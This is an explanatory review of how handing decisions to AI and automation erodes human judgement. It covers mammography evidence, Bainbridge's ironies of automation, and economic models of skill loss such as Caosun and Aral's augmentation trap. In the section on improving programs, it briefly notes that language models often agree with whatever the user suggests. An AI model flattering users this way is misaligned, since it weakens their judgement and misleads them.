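# How delegating decisions to automation can erode human judgement over time: models and evidence

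## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A person who hands decisions to an automated program, such as an autopilot or an AI agent, usually gets more done straight away. She also practises the task less and has less reason to check each result, so her judgement may weaken. If it does, the program becomes more valuable to her than when she adopted it. Psychologists have studied parts of this process for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. More recently, economists and physicists have built mathematical models of it, and doctors have begun to argue about whether it is happening in their clinics. It is still unclear where the process stops, and whether people then use their own abilities less than they should.

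### A day, a year and a career

A radiologist who reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with a program that marks suspicious areas has good reason to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading work. But such programs still miss many cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's program on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The program caught 54% of cancers, while the first human reader caught 44%.

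The radiologist's delegation share is the fraction of decisions, or of the work on each decision, that she leaves to the program. The right share depends partly on the program's capability (how good its output is when it works) and partly on its reliability (how often it works as intended). A capable program can be unreliable. For example, when testers ran the Google program on incoming cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold.

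On a busy afternoon the radiologist starts giving unmarked images a few seconds each. This is automation complacency, in which she checks the program too little and so misses its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias is a fault in the decision itself, as when she follows a wrong mark and calls a healthy woman back for more tests, or sees a faint shadow but dismisses it because the program has not marked it. The two overlap in practice. When she misses an unmarked tumour, she may never have looked at it or may have looked and dismissed it, and her report doesn't show which.

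A program's errors can mislead experts too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% when they worked with a program that had failed to mark them. In another, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when the advice on the screen was wrong. The experimenters included many program errors in both tests, so the figures are a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary clinic. Doctors can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI as one from a human.

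By the next morning her attention has recovered. If the program were down that day, she would read as well as she ever did.

A year later that may no longer be true. She has looked at thousands of images already marked by the program and searched few unmarked ones, so her unaided skill, meaning how well she reads without the program, may have declined. This is skill erosion, which medical writers usually call deskilling. It is hard to see while the program is running. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points to emerging evidence that good performance with assistance can conceal poorer performance without it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a high-stakes workplace where early gains hid a decline in expert judgement that became apparent only later. Direct evidence from diagnosis is thin. Sánchez's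 search found one study, of colonoscopy, and its before-and-after design doesn't rule out other explanations.

Late in her career she supervises trainees who have had the program since their first week. They have no skill to lose, so their risk is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because the program did the practice tasks. (*AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses a closely related term, "upskilling inhibition".) Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports a proposal by the data scientist Nan Liu and his team that never-skilling comes about in three ways: the program supplies answers, so students never build the reasoning; they never learn when to trust the output; and they never learn to monitor their own thinking. Cottingham adds that few data exist and that the reports often seem to conflict.

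Never-skilling can also contribute to automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held steady. Part of that gap is due to inexperience, since even with correct AI output the early-stage trainees put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right diagnostic category.

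These differences affect how researchers measure each problem. To observe complacency or bias, a researcher has to leave the program on and make it fail. Testing for erosion or never-skilling requires turning the program off, and telling the two apart requires a record of what the person could once do.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this problem decades before the current wave of medical AI. The paper is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

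An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that she hasn't practised while it was running. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may perform like a novice. She also recalls knowledge less efficiently when she rarely uses it. She will probably have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which demands more skill than average. She may also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel.

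Watching an automated process is also difficult. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. A more fundamental problem is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it decides faster than they can and weighs more variables, which is why the plant installed it.

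Bainbridge anticipated never-skilling, though she did not name it. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had run plants by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She also argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, and she called this "perhaps the final irony".

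Bainbridge's paper builds its argument from other people's studies and does not test whether operators of the most dependable plants are the least prepared. The argument also applies better to some settings than others. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing so automatically, and then nobody needs the skill to rescue it. Operators also get practice during normal work if alarms are frequent. Radiologists do not have to bring a runaway process under control, but like plant operators they can be left with the hard cases. If a program handles the easy images, they read the ambiguous ones and have fewer ordinary images to practise on.

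### Prediction and judgement

In everyday speech, all of the radiologist's expertise is judgement, but economists often mean something narrower. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a person who chooses an action *x* whose payoff, *u*(*x*, *θ*), depends on an unknown state of the world, *θ*. Prediction supplies information about *θ*. Judgement is the effort of working out *u*, that is, how good or bad each action would be in each state. For example, a bank must predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, and judge how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment or refuse an honest customer.

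The radiologist's work involves the same division between prediction and judgement. Suppose the program estimates a 10% chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so she should order one. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17%, and she should not. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the judgement of how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

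In this model, better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable, because the person can concentrate on the state she now knows has arisen. The exception is someone who judges so quickly that she would have worked out the payoffs in more than one state anyway; for her, prediction and judgement are substitutes. The result is reassuring for anyone who fears that programs make people redundant, but it assumes that only humans can judge. That assumption looked safer in 2019 than it does now. Greengrass cites experiments in which a large language model outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and of management, which includes deciding what to do about a disease.

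Another assumption, which matters more for skill, is that judging one case gives a person no experience that helps with the next. In the basic version of the model, then, a person who stops judging loses nothing by it. Bainbridge held roughly the opposite view about operators, arguing that their working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it was effective. If she is right, and if radiologists learn how much harm a missed cancer does partly by making predictions and seeing them fail, then handing over prediction can erode judgement in the economists' sense too.

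### The feedback loop

The radiologist delegates part of her reading, so she practises less. *Ontological deskilling* describes the lost practice as lost opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. Her unaided skill falls as a result. The program now compares better with her, even though it has not improved, so she delegates more and practises even less.

Any of these links can fail. The doctor may spend the time she saves on difficult cases, which give her a different kind of practice. Some skills barely fade. And if she notices that she is getting worse, she may delegate less, so that the feedback slows the decline instead of speeding it up.

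Even if every link holds, the loop can stop before the program does everything. An invented example shows why. The radiologist's unaided skill is scored out of 100, and each year she loses a tenth of it. Courses and conferences restore 4 points a year. Practice restores up to 5 more, in proportion to the share of images she reads herself. Before the program arrives, she reads every image, and her skill stays at 90 because she gains and loses 9 points a year. She then delegates 30% of her reading to the program, plus one percentage point for every point her skill falls below 90.

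| Years since adoption | Unaided skill | Delegation share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 30% |
| 10 | 78 | 42% |
| 20 | 71 | 49% |
| 30 | 66 | 54% |
| Long run | 60 | 60% |

At a skill of 60 and a delegation share of 60%, she loses 6 points a year and regains 6, so her skill and delegation share stop changing. This is called a steady state. If she had kept her delegation share at 30%, her skill would have settled at 75, so the feedback accounts for half of the eventual 30-point fall from 90 to 60. A trainee who starts from zero under the same rules also climbs towards 60 and never gets near 90.

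These rules lead to the same steady state wherever a person begins, but other rules can make the starting point matter. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models skill and adoption as affecting each other. Its simulations estimate how likely a population is to end with everyone using AI, given how skilled the non-users are at the start.

Whether entering the loop is worthwhile depends on how much the decision-maker values future results. A discount rate measures how fast that value falls the further away the results are: at 8% a year, £100 due in ten years is worth about £46 today, and at 3% it is worth about £74. Suppose a program saves a clinic £10,000 a year, starting now. After ten years the doctors' skills have faded, and their extra errors cost £15,000 a year from then on. The program still saves £10,000 a year, so the clinic gains £10,000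 a year for the first decade and loses £5,000 a year after that. At a discount rate of 8%, these gains and losses are together worth about £41,000 today, and the clinic should adopt the program. At 3%, they are worth about minus £40,000, and it should not. The break-even rate is a little over 4%.

The clinic that adopts at 8% ends up with a steady-state loss, meaning that its long-run output is lower than before adoption. Adoption was still worth it to the people who chose it, who accepted the later loss in exchange for a decade of higher output.

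### Three meanings of under-use

People who say that automation leaves human capacity under-used may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The simplest comparison is with the past: people use less of their own skill than before adoption, or the work as a whole goes worse. Skill and output must be considered separately because a capable program can more than make up for a weaker doctor. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives separate results for steady-state skill and steady-state productivity. In the clinic above, both skill and output are worse than before adoption.

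A second way to judge delegation is by whether it serves the decision-maker's own interests. By this standard, the clinic that discounts at 8% has no problem. The radiologist has one if she keeps putting off her plan to read twenty images unaided every Friday, or if she does not know that she is slipping. People can misjudge this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done with it.

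The third comparison is with what would be best for society. It differs from the second whenever there is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the person deciding does not count. A radiologist who keeps her unaided skill can train juniors who will later work elsewhere, and she can catch a fault in a program that many hospitals share. If nobody pays her for either, she may sensibly let the skill go even though everyone else would prefer that she kept it. People can also use too much human capacity. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless management was present, and a doctor may read unaided to protect her standing when a program would have found more cancers.

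A fall in skill may be none of these things. Pocket calculators left most adults worse at long division, and few of them have reason to regret it. Agrawal and colleagues give a similar case from bookkeeping, where spreadsheets took over the recalculation that clerks used to do by hand and made accountants and analysts far more productive. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* calls the present worry about doctors only "superficially analogous" to earlier panics over new technology. One difference is how the tools fail. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, as a calculator does when its battery is flat. When a program misses a tumour on a mammogram, it leaves the image unmarked, just as it would for a healthy woman, and the reader needs the old skill to tell the two apart.

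## Theory: a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill

A clinic that accepts fading skills in exchange for ten years of savings may be acting rationally by its own standards. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model when that trade is rational and what happens when one person makes it and another loses the skill. The original version, released in April 2026, describes one worker, one task and one program. Catrinescu (2026), who builds on its equations in *The Capability Transfer*, notes that Caosun and Aral have since revised the paper.

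### The model

The worker's unaided skill is *S*. She leaves a share *u* of her work to the program, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), and produces

*p* = (1 − *u*)*S* + [*α* + *βS* − *γu*]*u*.

The first term is the work she does herself, and the square bracket is what she gets from each unit of work she delegates. Anyone would get *α*, regardless of skill, but *βS* depends on her skill. A good lawyer, for example, gets more out of a machine-drafted contract because she can see what is wrong with it. *β* is the value of her skill in delegated work relative to its value in her own work. At 0.3, her skill is worth 30% as much in delegated work; at 1, it is worth the same; and above 1, the program makes skill more valuable. Finally, *γ* makes returns diminish, as they would if she delegated the most suitable work first.

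Her skill changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *κ*[*S̄*(1 − *u*) − *S*].

Here *S̄* is her potential, the skill she reaches by doing everything herself. If she delegates a quarter of her work, her skill moves toward three quarters of *S̄*. The constant *κ* sets the speed, which is the same for learning and forgetting. At *κ* = 0.3 a year, half of any gap between her skill and the level it is moving toward closes in about 2.3 years, so a worker who stops using the program eventually regains all her skill.

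At every moment she chooses the *u* that maximises her total future output, with output *t* years away multiplied by *e*^(−*δt*), where *δ* is her discount rate. She knows both equations, so she foresees any loss of skill.

The best *u* balances a gain today against a loss later. Delegating a little more changes today's output by *α* + (*β* − 1)*S* − 2*γu* per unit of work. It also lowers her skill at the rate *κS̄*, and each unit of skill is worth *V*′(*S*) to her, the discounted future output that a little more skill would bring. She stops delegating where gain and loss are equal:

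*u* = [*α* + (*β* − 1)*S* − *κS̄V*′(*S*)] / 2*γ*.

If the formula gives a number below 0, she leaves the program alone, and if it gives a number above 1, she delegates everything.

### A worked case

Let *β* = 1, *γ* = 1, *κ* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.1, *S̄* = 1 and *α* = 1. The worker starts at full skill, so before the program arrives she produces 1 a year, and all her future output is worth 10. The program is strong enough to double her output on the first small portion of work she hands over.

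With *β* = 1, an extra unit of skill adds one unit to her output however much she delegates. This advantage fades at the rate *κ*, and she discounts what remains at the rate *δ*, so the extra skill is worth 1/(*δ* + *κ*) = 2.5. Each unit of delegation therefore lowers the discounted value of her future output by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. Her best delegation share is (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125, or an eighth of her work.

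Her output jumps at once from 1 to about 1.109. Her skill then drifts down from 1 towards 0.875, and her output drifts down with it because skill matters in everything she does. Output drops below 1 after about 6.9 years and settles at about 0.984. Her discounted total still rises from 10 to about 10.16. She accepts an eventual permanent loss of 1.6% of output because, at a discount rate of 10%, the nearly seven years of higher output outweigh it.

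Foresight makes a large difference. A worker who cared only about today's output would delegate half her work. Her output would jump to 1.25 but end at 0.75, and the whole path would be worth only 8.75 at a 10% discount rate. The foresighted worker still delegates, but only a quarter as much. Caosun and Aral conclude that raising awareness of skill erosion will not prevent it. That is true of their worker, who already foresees the erosion, but much less obviously true of people who have not thought about it.

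When *β* = 1, *S* drops out of the formula for *u*, so the worker keeps delegating an eighth of her work however far her skill falls. Steady-state skill loss can therefore arise without a feedback loop.

### When adoption ends in a loss

She adopts the program if *α* is above 0.75, because the first unit of delegated work adds *α* to output and reduces future output by 0.75. In the long run, a delegation share of *u* lowers her skill by *u* and adds *αu* − *u*² to output, so her output ends up above 1 only if *α* − *u* is greater than 1. At her best choice, *u* = (*α* − 0.75)/2, this condition becomes *α* > 1.25. If *α* is between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts the program and ends up with a steady-state loss.

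With *β* still equal to 1, the two thresholds for any *κ* and *δ* are *S̄* multiplied by 1 − *δ*/(*κ* + *δ*) and by 1 + *δ*/(*κ* + *δ*). If skill recovers at the same rate as the worker discounts the future, the band of losses runs from 0.5*S̄* to 1.5*S̄*. If it recovers ten times as fast, the band shrinks to between 0.91*S̄* and 1.09*S̄*. As the discount rate approaches zero, the band closes, so a perfectly patient worker never chooses a loss.

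The worked case, at *α* = 1, is the bottom of the band. A worker whose program improves from 0.75 to 1 therefore ends up producing less in the long run, even though the discounted total, which is what she cares about, goes up. The size of the loss depends on *γ*, and at *γ* = 1 it never exceeds 1.6%. In their charts of deployment types, Caosun and Aral use *γ* = 0.15, which makes returns diminish much more slowly. At *α* = 1 the worker would then delegate five sixths of her work and lose about 10% of her output.

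They also prove a version that does not depend on these equations. Whenever a little delegation raises output now by less than the resulting loss of skill eventually lowers it, long-run output falls. This condition contains no discount rate, so it shows that a loss can happen but not that a foresighted person would choose it. With the numbers above, the condition holds for every *α* between 0 and 1, but the decision-maker refuses any program with *α* below 0.75.

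### Five types of deployment

Letting both *α* and *β* vary, Caosun and Aral sort deployments by what a foresighted decision-maker would do and where output ends up.

| Type | Delegation | Long-run output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Unchanged | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Part of the work | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with drafts from a language model |
| III | All of the work | Lower | Customer service scripting |
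| IV | Part of the work | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | All of the work | Higher | Data entry, templated correspondence |

As the program in the worked case improves, it passes from type I to type II at *α* = 0.75, to type IV at 1.25, and to type V at 2.75, where the worker delegates everything. It never becomes type III, which requires a *γ* below 0.25 with the other numbers unchanged. At *γ* = 0.15 and *α* = 1.1, for example, she delegates all her work, her skill falls towards zero, and the program alone produces 0.95, compared with the 1 she used to produce.

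The examples in the table are illustrations, and nobody has measured *α* or *β* for these jobs. Putting experienced doctors in type IV assumes an answer to a question that doctors are debating. Caosun and Aral made one check against data, applying ratings of how much judgement an occupation requires, as a stand-in for *β*, to published experiments. Among the seven with enough data, this stand-in separated three in which AI helped weaker workers more from two in which it helped stronger workers more. They had no stand-in for *α*, and they point out that the check does not test their predictions about skill over time.

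A job can also change type while the program stays the same. A consultant who uses AI for background research and then reframes the analysis for her client relies on her own understanding, so *β* is high. If her firm has her pass on the AI's draft unchanged, *β* is low.

### The augmentation trap

A worker who chooses how much to delegate cannot make herself worse off by her own reckoning, because she was free to refuse the program. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for deployments in which somebody else chooses how much she delegates and her total, discounted at her own rate, ends up lower than if the program had never arrived.

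A short-sighted manager can lead a worker into the trap. Suppose he expects to move on in about three years and so discounts at 33% a year, while the worker discounts at 10%. In the worked case he sets her delegation share at 0.26, about twice what she would choose. Her output jumps to 1.19 and is still 1.04 when he leaves after three years. It drops below 1 a year and a half later and settles at 0.93. At her discount rate, the whole path is worth 9.97, slightly less than the 10 she would have had without the program. She is worse off with the program whenever the manager's discount rate is above 30%. In another example from Caosun and Aral, with *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 1.3 and the same two discount rates, the manager chooses a share of 0.26 and the worker would choose 0.14. His choice leaves her skill 14% lower than hers would.

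All this assumes that the worker's reward is her output, which fits a self-employed consultant better than a salaried radiologist. If her pay doesn't depend on her output, much of the later loss falls on her employer. The conflict of interest is then between the manager and the firm's owners, as Caosun and Aral also mention. It can also arise within one person whose promotion depends on this quarter's results.

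The other cause of the trap is that skill has value outside the job, which is an externality from the firm's point of view. Caosun and Aral add a term *ωS* to the worker's reward, where *ω* is the value of a unit of skill elsewhere relative to its value in her unaided work. Skill helps her find another job, and she may also use it in side projects or like understanding things for herself. A software engineer has a higher *ω* in a city full of employers than in a company town.

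Now suppose the firm is as patient as the worker but ignores *ω*. In the worked case it still sets her share at 0.125. She is in the trap if *ω* is above one sixth, because the skill she loses is then worth more to her than the 0.16 gain in discounted output. At one sixth she would have chosen half the delegation share that the firm chose, and at one third or more she would have refused the program.

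The trap comes from mediocre programs. With *β* = 1, the manager who discounts at 33% harms the worker only while *α* is below about 1.02. When *α* is 1.1, he still delegates far more of her work than she would like, but she ends up better off than she would have been without the program. Caosun and Aral suggest an experiment in which a firm would pay some managers short-term bonuses and others for results over several years. The first group should use AI more and see more skill erosion, but only in deployments close to the band of losses.

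### Experts and novices

When *β* is below 1, a skilled worker gives up more by delegating than an unskilled one does, so she delegates less. If her skill declines, she delegates more, which erodes her skill further. Her skill usually still settles at a single steady state, because forgetting slows as there is less left to forget. But if delegation responds strongly enough to skill, there are two possible steady states, separated by a threshold level of skill. Workers who start below the threshold lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach their full potential.

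In Caosun and Aral's example, *β* = 0.3, *S̄* = 5, *κ* = 0.1, *γ* = 1, *α* = 2.5 and *δ* = 0.1, and the threshold is a skill of about 1.67. They present this as the result of the best policy, but the arithmetic fits a worker who considers only today's output. Her rule is *u* = (2.5 − 0.7*S*)/2, which gives the same threshold. A beginner with no skill who follows this rule delegates everything and produces 1.5 a year for ever, a discounted value of 15. If she practised unaided instead, her skill would climb towards 5 and her output would have a discounted value of 25. In this example, every worker with foresight reaches full skill, wherever she starts.

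With a better program, the split returns even for foresighted workers. At *α* = 4.5, full automation produces 3.5 a year for someone with no skill, which is worth 35 to a beginner, compared with 25 from learning the job. An expert with a skill of 5 gets 50 by working alone and only 42.5 by delegating everything. The beginner therefore does best by staying unskilled, and the expert by keeping her skill. The split requires a program good enough that a beginner gains more from delegating than from learning, but still worse than an expert.

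The outcome therefore depends heavily on the manager's patience. Caosun and Aral argue that a manager slightly more impatient than the worker raises the threshold, so that a worker who would have become an expert under her own plan loses all her skill under his. In an extreme case of the example with *α* = 2.5, a manager who cared only about today would reduce every worker with skill below 1.67 to zero, while the same workers would all reach 5 if they planned for themselves. Slow learning makes the problem worse, because beginners wait longer to benefit from practice.

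### Choosing effort instead of a share

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, unlike in the model above, a person decides how hard to try, and this is her only decision. Her effort combines with her skill and the program's help to produce an input, and she adds effort until a little more is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose that for some task she stops at 10 units of input, and that her skill and the program together supply 6, so her effort supplies the other 4. If the program improves enough to supply 2 more units, she cuts her effort to 2 units and output stays the same.

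Effort also builds skill, which otherwise decays at a constant rate. A better program therefore moves people towards lower skill levels. At any skill level they produce at least as much as before, but more of them are at low levels, so average output can fall. This is much the same effect as the worsening between 0.75 and 1 in Caosun and Aral's model. Both results depend on skill decaying, and *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* finds the effect unlikely for basic skills that people hardly ever forget.

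Most of that paper is about short-sighted people, but an appendix models a person with foresight whose skill is either low or high. At the high level she behaves like a short-sighted person, because she cannot move any higher and effort does not slow the decay of skill. At the low level she counts the value of moving up, so she makes at least as much effort as a short-sighted person would, and the more patient she is, the more effort she makes. But her effort falls as the program improves, because the program replaces some of it directly and also narrows the gap between what a skilled and an unskilled person can achieve, which gives her less reason to learn. Her long-run output can still fall if skill decays fast enough and effort matters enough for learning.

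So in both models, foresight reduces the loss of skill but doesn't eliminate it. Neither model covers people who know the better plan but can't stick to it, or people who come to rely on a program through trial and error.

### If the worker learns from the program

Caosun and Aral assume that delegated work teaches the worker nothing, which they list among their model's limitations. The evidence is mixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites an OECD synthesis of studies in which people did better while they had generative AI. Several of those studies found no advantage, and sometimes worse performance, once people lost access. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. Catrinescu describes a school trial in which the same AI model lowered later unaided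 exam results in one design but not in another. These results make it hard to defend a single number for how much people learn from a program.

Suppose each delegated hour teaches the worker a fraction *ℓ* of what an unaided hour does. With *β* = 1, both thresholds shrink by the same proportion, to 0.75(1 − *ℓ*) and 1.25(1 − *ℓ*). If *ℓ* is one fifth, the band of losses runs from 0.6 to 1, so the worker in the worked case just breaks even. If *ℓ* is one half, she ends up with an output of about 1.06 and no loss. But she also delegates 31% of her work instead of 12.5%, because each delegated hour now reduces her skill by less. Her skill therefore settles at 0.84, below the 0.875 of the original case, even though the program now teaches her something.

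*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models learning in more detail. Workers less skilled than the program learn both from cases it assists with and from cases in which they can't rely on it. They get little useful output to learn from if the program never works, and little practice at coping alone if it never fails. As failures become rarer, the firm has to keep workers more involved to maintain their skill. Bainbridge had a similar fear about dependable plants. Workers who disengage completely keep some of their skill, whereas in Caosun and Aral's model they eventually lose all of it.

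The model's assumption that there is only one task and one kind of skill also matters. A programmer who delegates routine code may forget the details of a language but get better at designing systems or judging the program's output. Caosun and Aral accept that such gains could outweigh the loss even in type II. In the worked case, new skills that added only 1.6% to the decision-maker's output would cancel the loss.

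### A program that keeps improving

The assumption that *α* and *β* are fixed looks weakest now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need (METR, 2026). In its original data, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

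That doesn't mean *α* doubles every 3.6 months, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and *α* is the extra output that one worker gets from the program in one job. A program that can finish longer tasks may add a lot to her output, or nothing if her tasks were always short. The measurements are also rough. In January 2026 METR reported that the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times its central estimate, and that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

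Still, a much slower rise in *α* can also change the result. When *β* = 1, the rule for *u* holds even as *α* changes, because a unit of skill adds one unit to output whatever the program can do. The worker can therefore set her delegation share by today's *α* without forecasting the program's next version. For the worked case, the table compares a fixed program with one whose *α* rises by 0.05 a year.

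| Years since adoption | Output, *α* fixed at 1 | Skill, *α* fixed at 1 | Output, *α* rising | Skill, *α* rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.46 |

The improving program reaches 1.25, the end of the band of losses, after five years, and the worker's output never drops below 1 in that time. Even a rise of 0.01 a year is enough to keep her output above 1 throughout, though the program then takes 25 years to leave the band. This is because she gets the benefit of each improvement at once, while her skill takes years to decline as she delegates more. If *α* did double every 3.6 months, it would cross the whole band, from 0.75 to 1.25, in less than three months, and her skill would barely have changed.

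However, progress has to continue until *α* passes 1.25. If the program stopped improving at *α* = 1.1, her skill would adjust fully to her delegation share and the steady-state loss would return, at about 1.3%. Faster progress also shortens the augmentation trap, because the manager who discounts at 33% stops harming the worker once *α* passes 1.02.

For other values of *β*, the worker does need a forecast. If *β* is below 1 and she expects to delegate more in future, skill is worth less to her today, so she lets it decline sooner than the current program would justify. If *β* is above 1, the same expectation is a reason to keep practising. *β* can also change. Caosun and Aral point out that users tend to drift from active use of a tool to passive acceptance, and that language models often agree with whatever the user suggests. Both lower *β*, so a deployment can move from type IV to type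 II without anyone changing the program.

A rising *α* offsets the fall in output but speeds up the loss of skill. After 20 years with the improving program, the worker in the table produces 32% more than she did before it arrived, but without it she would produce less than half of what she once did. Caosun and Aral assume that the program never fails and is never withdrawn, so the worker in their model has no reason to maintain any skill as a backup. If she lost the program, she would need 2.3 years to close half the gap to her old skill.

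## Theory: temptation, trial and error, and two possible outcomes

The worker in Caosun and Aral's model foresees every loss of skill and sticks to her plan. Many people who use AI are not like this. They may know they should practise but still take the quick answer, go by whatever has worked best lately, or copy a colleague who seems to be doing well. Several models from 2026 describe such people. In some of these models, two people start with the same AI program and nearly the same skill, but one ends up doing everything herself and the other delegating everything.

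### The cost of resisting an easy payoff

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher tempted by quick results. In each period she chooses between a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields nothing until the next period. Success on the long project has a discounted value of *G*, which is greater than 1. She can do either project alone or leave it to an AI agent. While she is unskilled, the AI succeeds more often than she does, but using it keeps her unskilled. If she works alone, she can become skilled by the next period, and a skilled researcher always succeeds.

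Her payoff for the period is

*r* − *α*(*τ* − *r*)² + *d*.

Here *r* is the expected immediate payoff of her action, *d* is its expected discounted payoff next period, and *τ* is the largest immediate payoff she could have had. *α* measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation (in Caosun and Aral's model, the same letter stood for the program's output). Because of the square, passing up twice as much immediate payoff quadruples the penalty for resisting temptation.

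An AI that she never uses can therefore still hurt her, because it raises *τ*. That could not happen to Caosun and Aral's worker.

Suppose the researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and the AI 60% of the time, with *G* = 1.5 and *α* = 1. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, minus a temptation penalty of 0.4² for passing up the short one, which leaves 0.44. The short project is worth 0.40, so she does the long one. With AI, the largest immediate payoff available to her is 0.6. The temptation penalty for doing the long project alone rises to 0.6², while the penalty for doing the short project alone is only 0.2² because it gives her 0.4 immediately.

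| What she does | Payoff without AI | Payoff with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Long project, alone | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.54 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.60 |

Whether she takes the 0.60 depends on her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. Suppose it is 0.9. Using the AI for ever is worth an average of 0.60 per period. Working alone now and being skilled from then on, when each period is worth 1, gives an average of 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.936. So she doesn't use the AI, but she does the short project instead of the long one. Fudenberg and Levine call this *reversal*. Without the AI, her average would have been slightly higher, at 0.944.

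Reversal changes what she works on, but in this example she still becomes skilled one period later, as she would have without AI. Reversal would slow her learning only if long projects taught her more than short ones, which a more general version of the model allows.

The reversal also depends on the square in the formula. If temptation instead lowered her payoff by 0.4 for every unit she passed up, the two projects would again be worth 0.44 and 0.40 to her without AI. With AI available, they would be worth 0.36 and 0.32. Both values fall by 0.08, so she would still prefer the long project.

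AI does leave a less patient researcher less skilled, an outcome called *discouragement*. If her discount factor falls below 0.375 and all the numbers in the table, including *G*, stay the same, she takes the 0.60, doing short projects with AI and never becoming skilled. Without AI, she would have done the long project and learned from it.

In *blowing off*, she sticks with the long project but has the AI do it. If *α* is 0.4 instead of 1, the long project with AI yields about 0.76, more than anything else she can do this period, and she chooses it whenever her discount factor is below about 0.47. A researcher who felt no temptation would do the same only below 0.33. So ordinary impatience, like that of Caosun and Aral's worker, can cause blowing off without any failure of self-control, and temptation extends it to more patient researchers.

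In the fourth effect, *encouragement*, AI instead leads the researcher to learn when she otherwise would not have. Skill is itself a source of temptation in this model, because a skilled researcher can always have a payoff of 1 at once and so finds long projects harder to stick to. Let *G* = 5 and *α* = 6, with the same success rates as before. Without AI, an unskilled researcher who works on long projects gets 0.4 × 5 − 6 × 0.4² = 1.04 per period. A skilled one gives in to temptation and does short projects, which yield 1. The researcher therefore prefers to stay unskilled. With AI, she faces temptation even when unskilled, and the most she can get without skill falls to 0.84. At a discount factor of 0.9, she now does better by working alone and becoming skilled, for an average of about 0.92.

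She ends up more skilled but worse off, since she had 1.04 before. Fudenberg and Levine's condition for encouragement is also hard to meet. With these success rates, the long project must be worth more than about 4.2 times as much as the short one, and she must have been avoiding skill to avoid temptation. Still, the example shows that greater skill doesn't always mean greater welfare.

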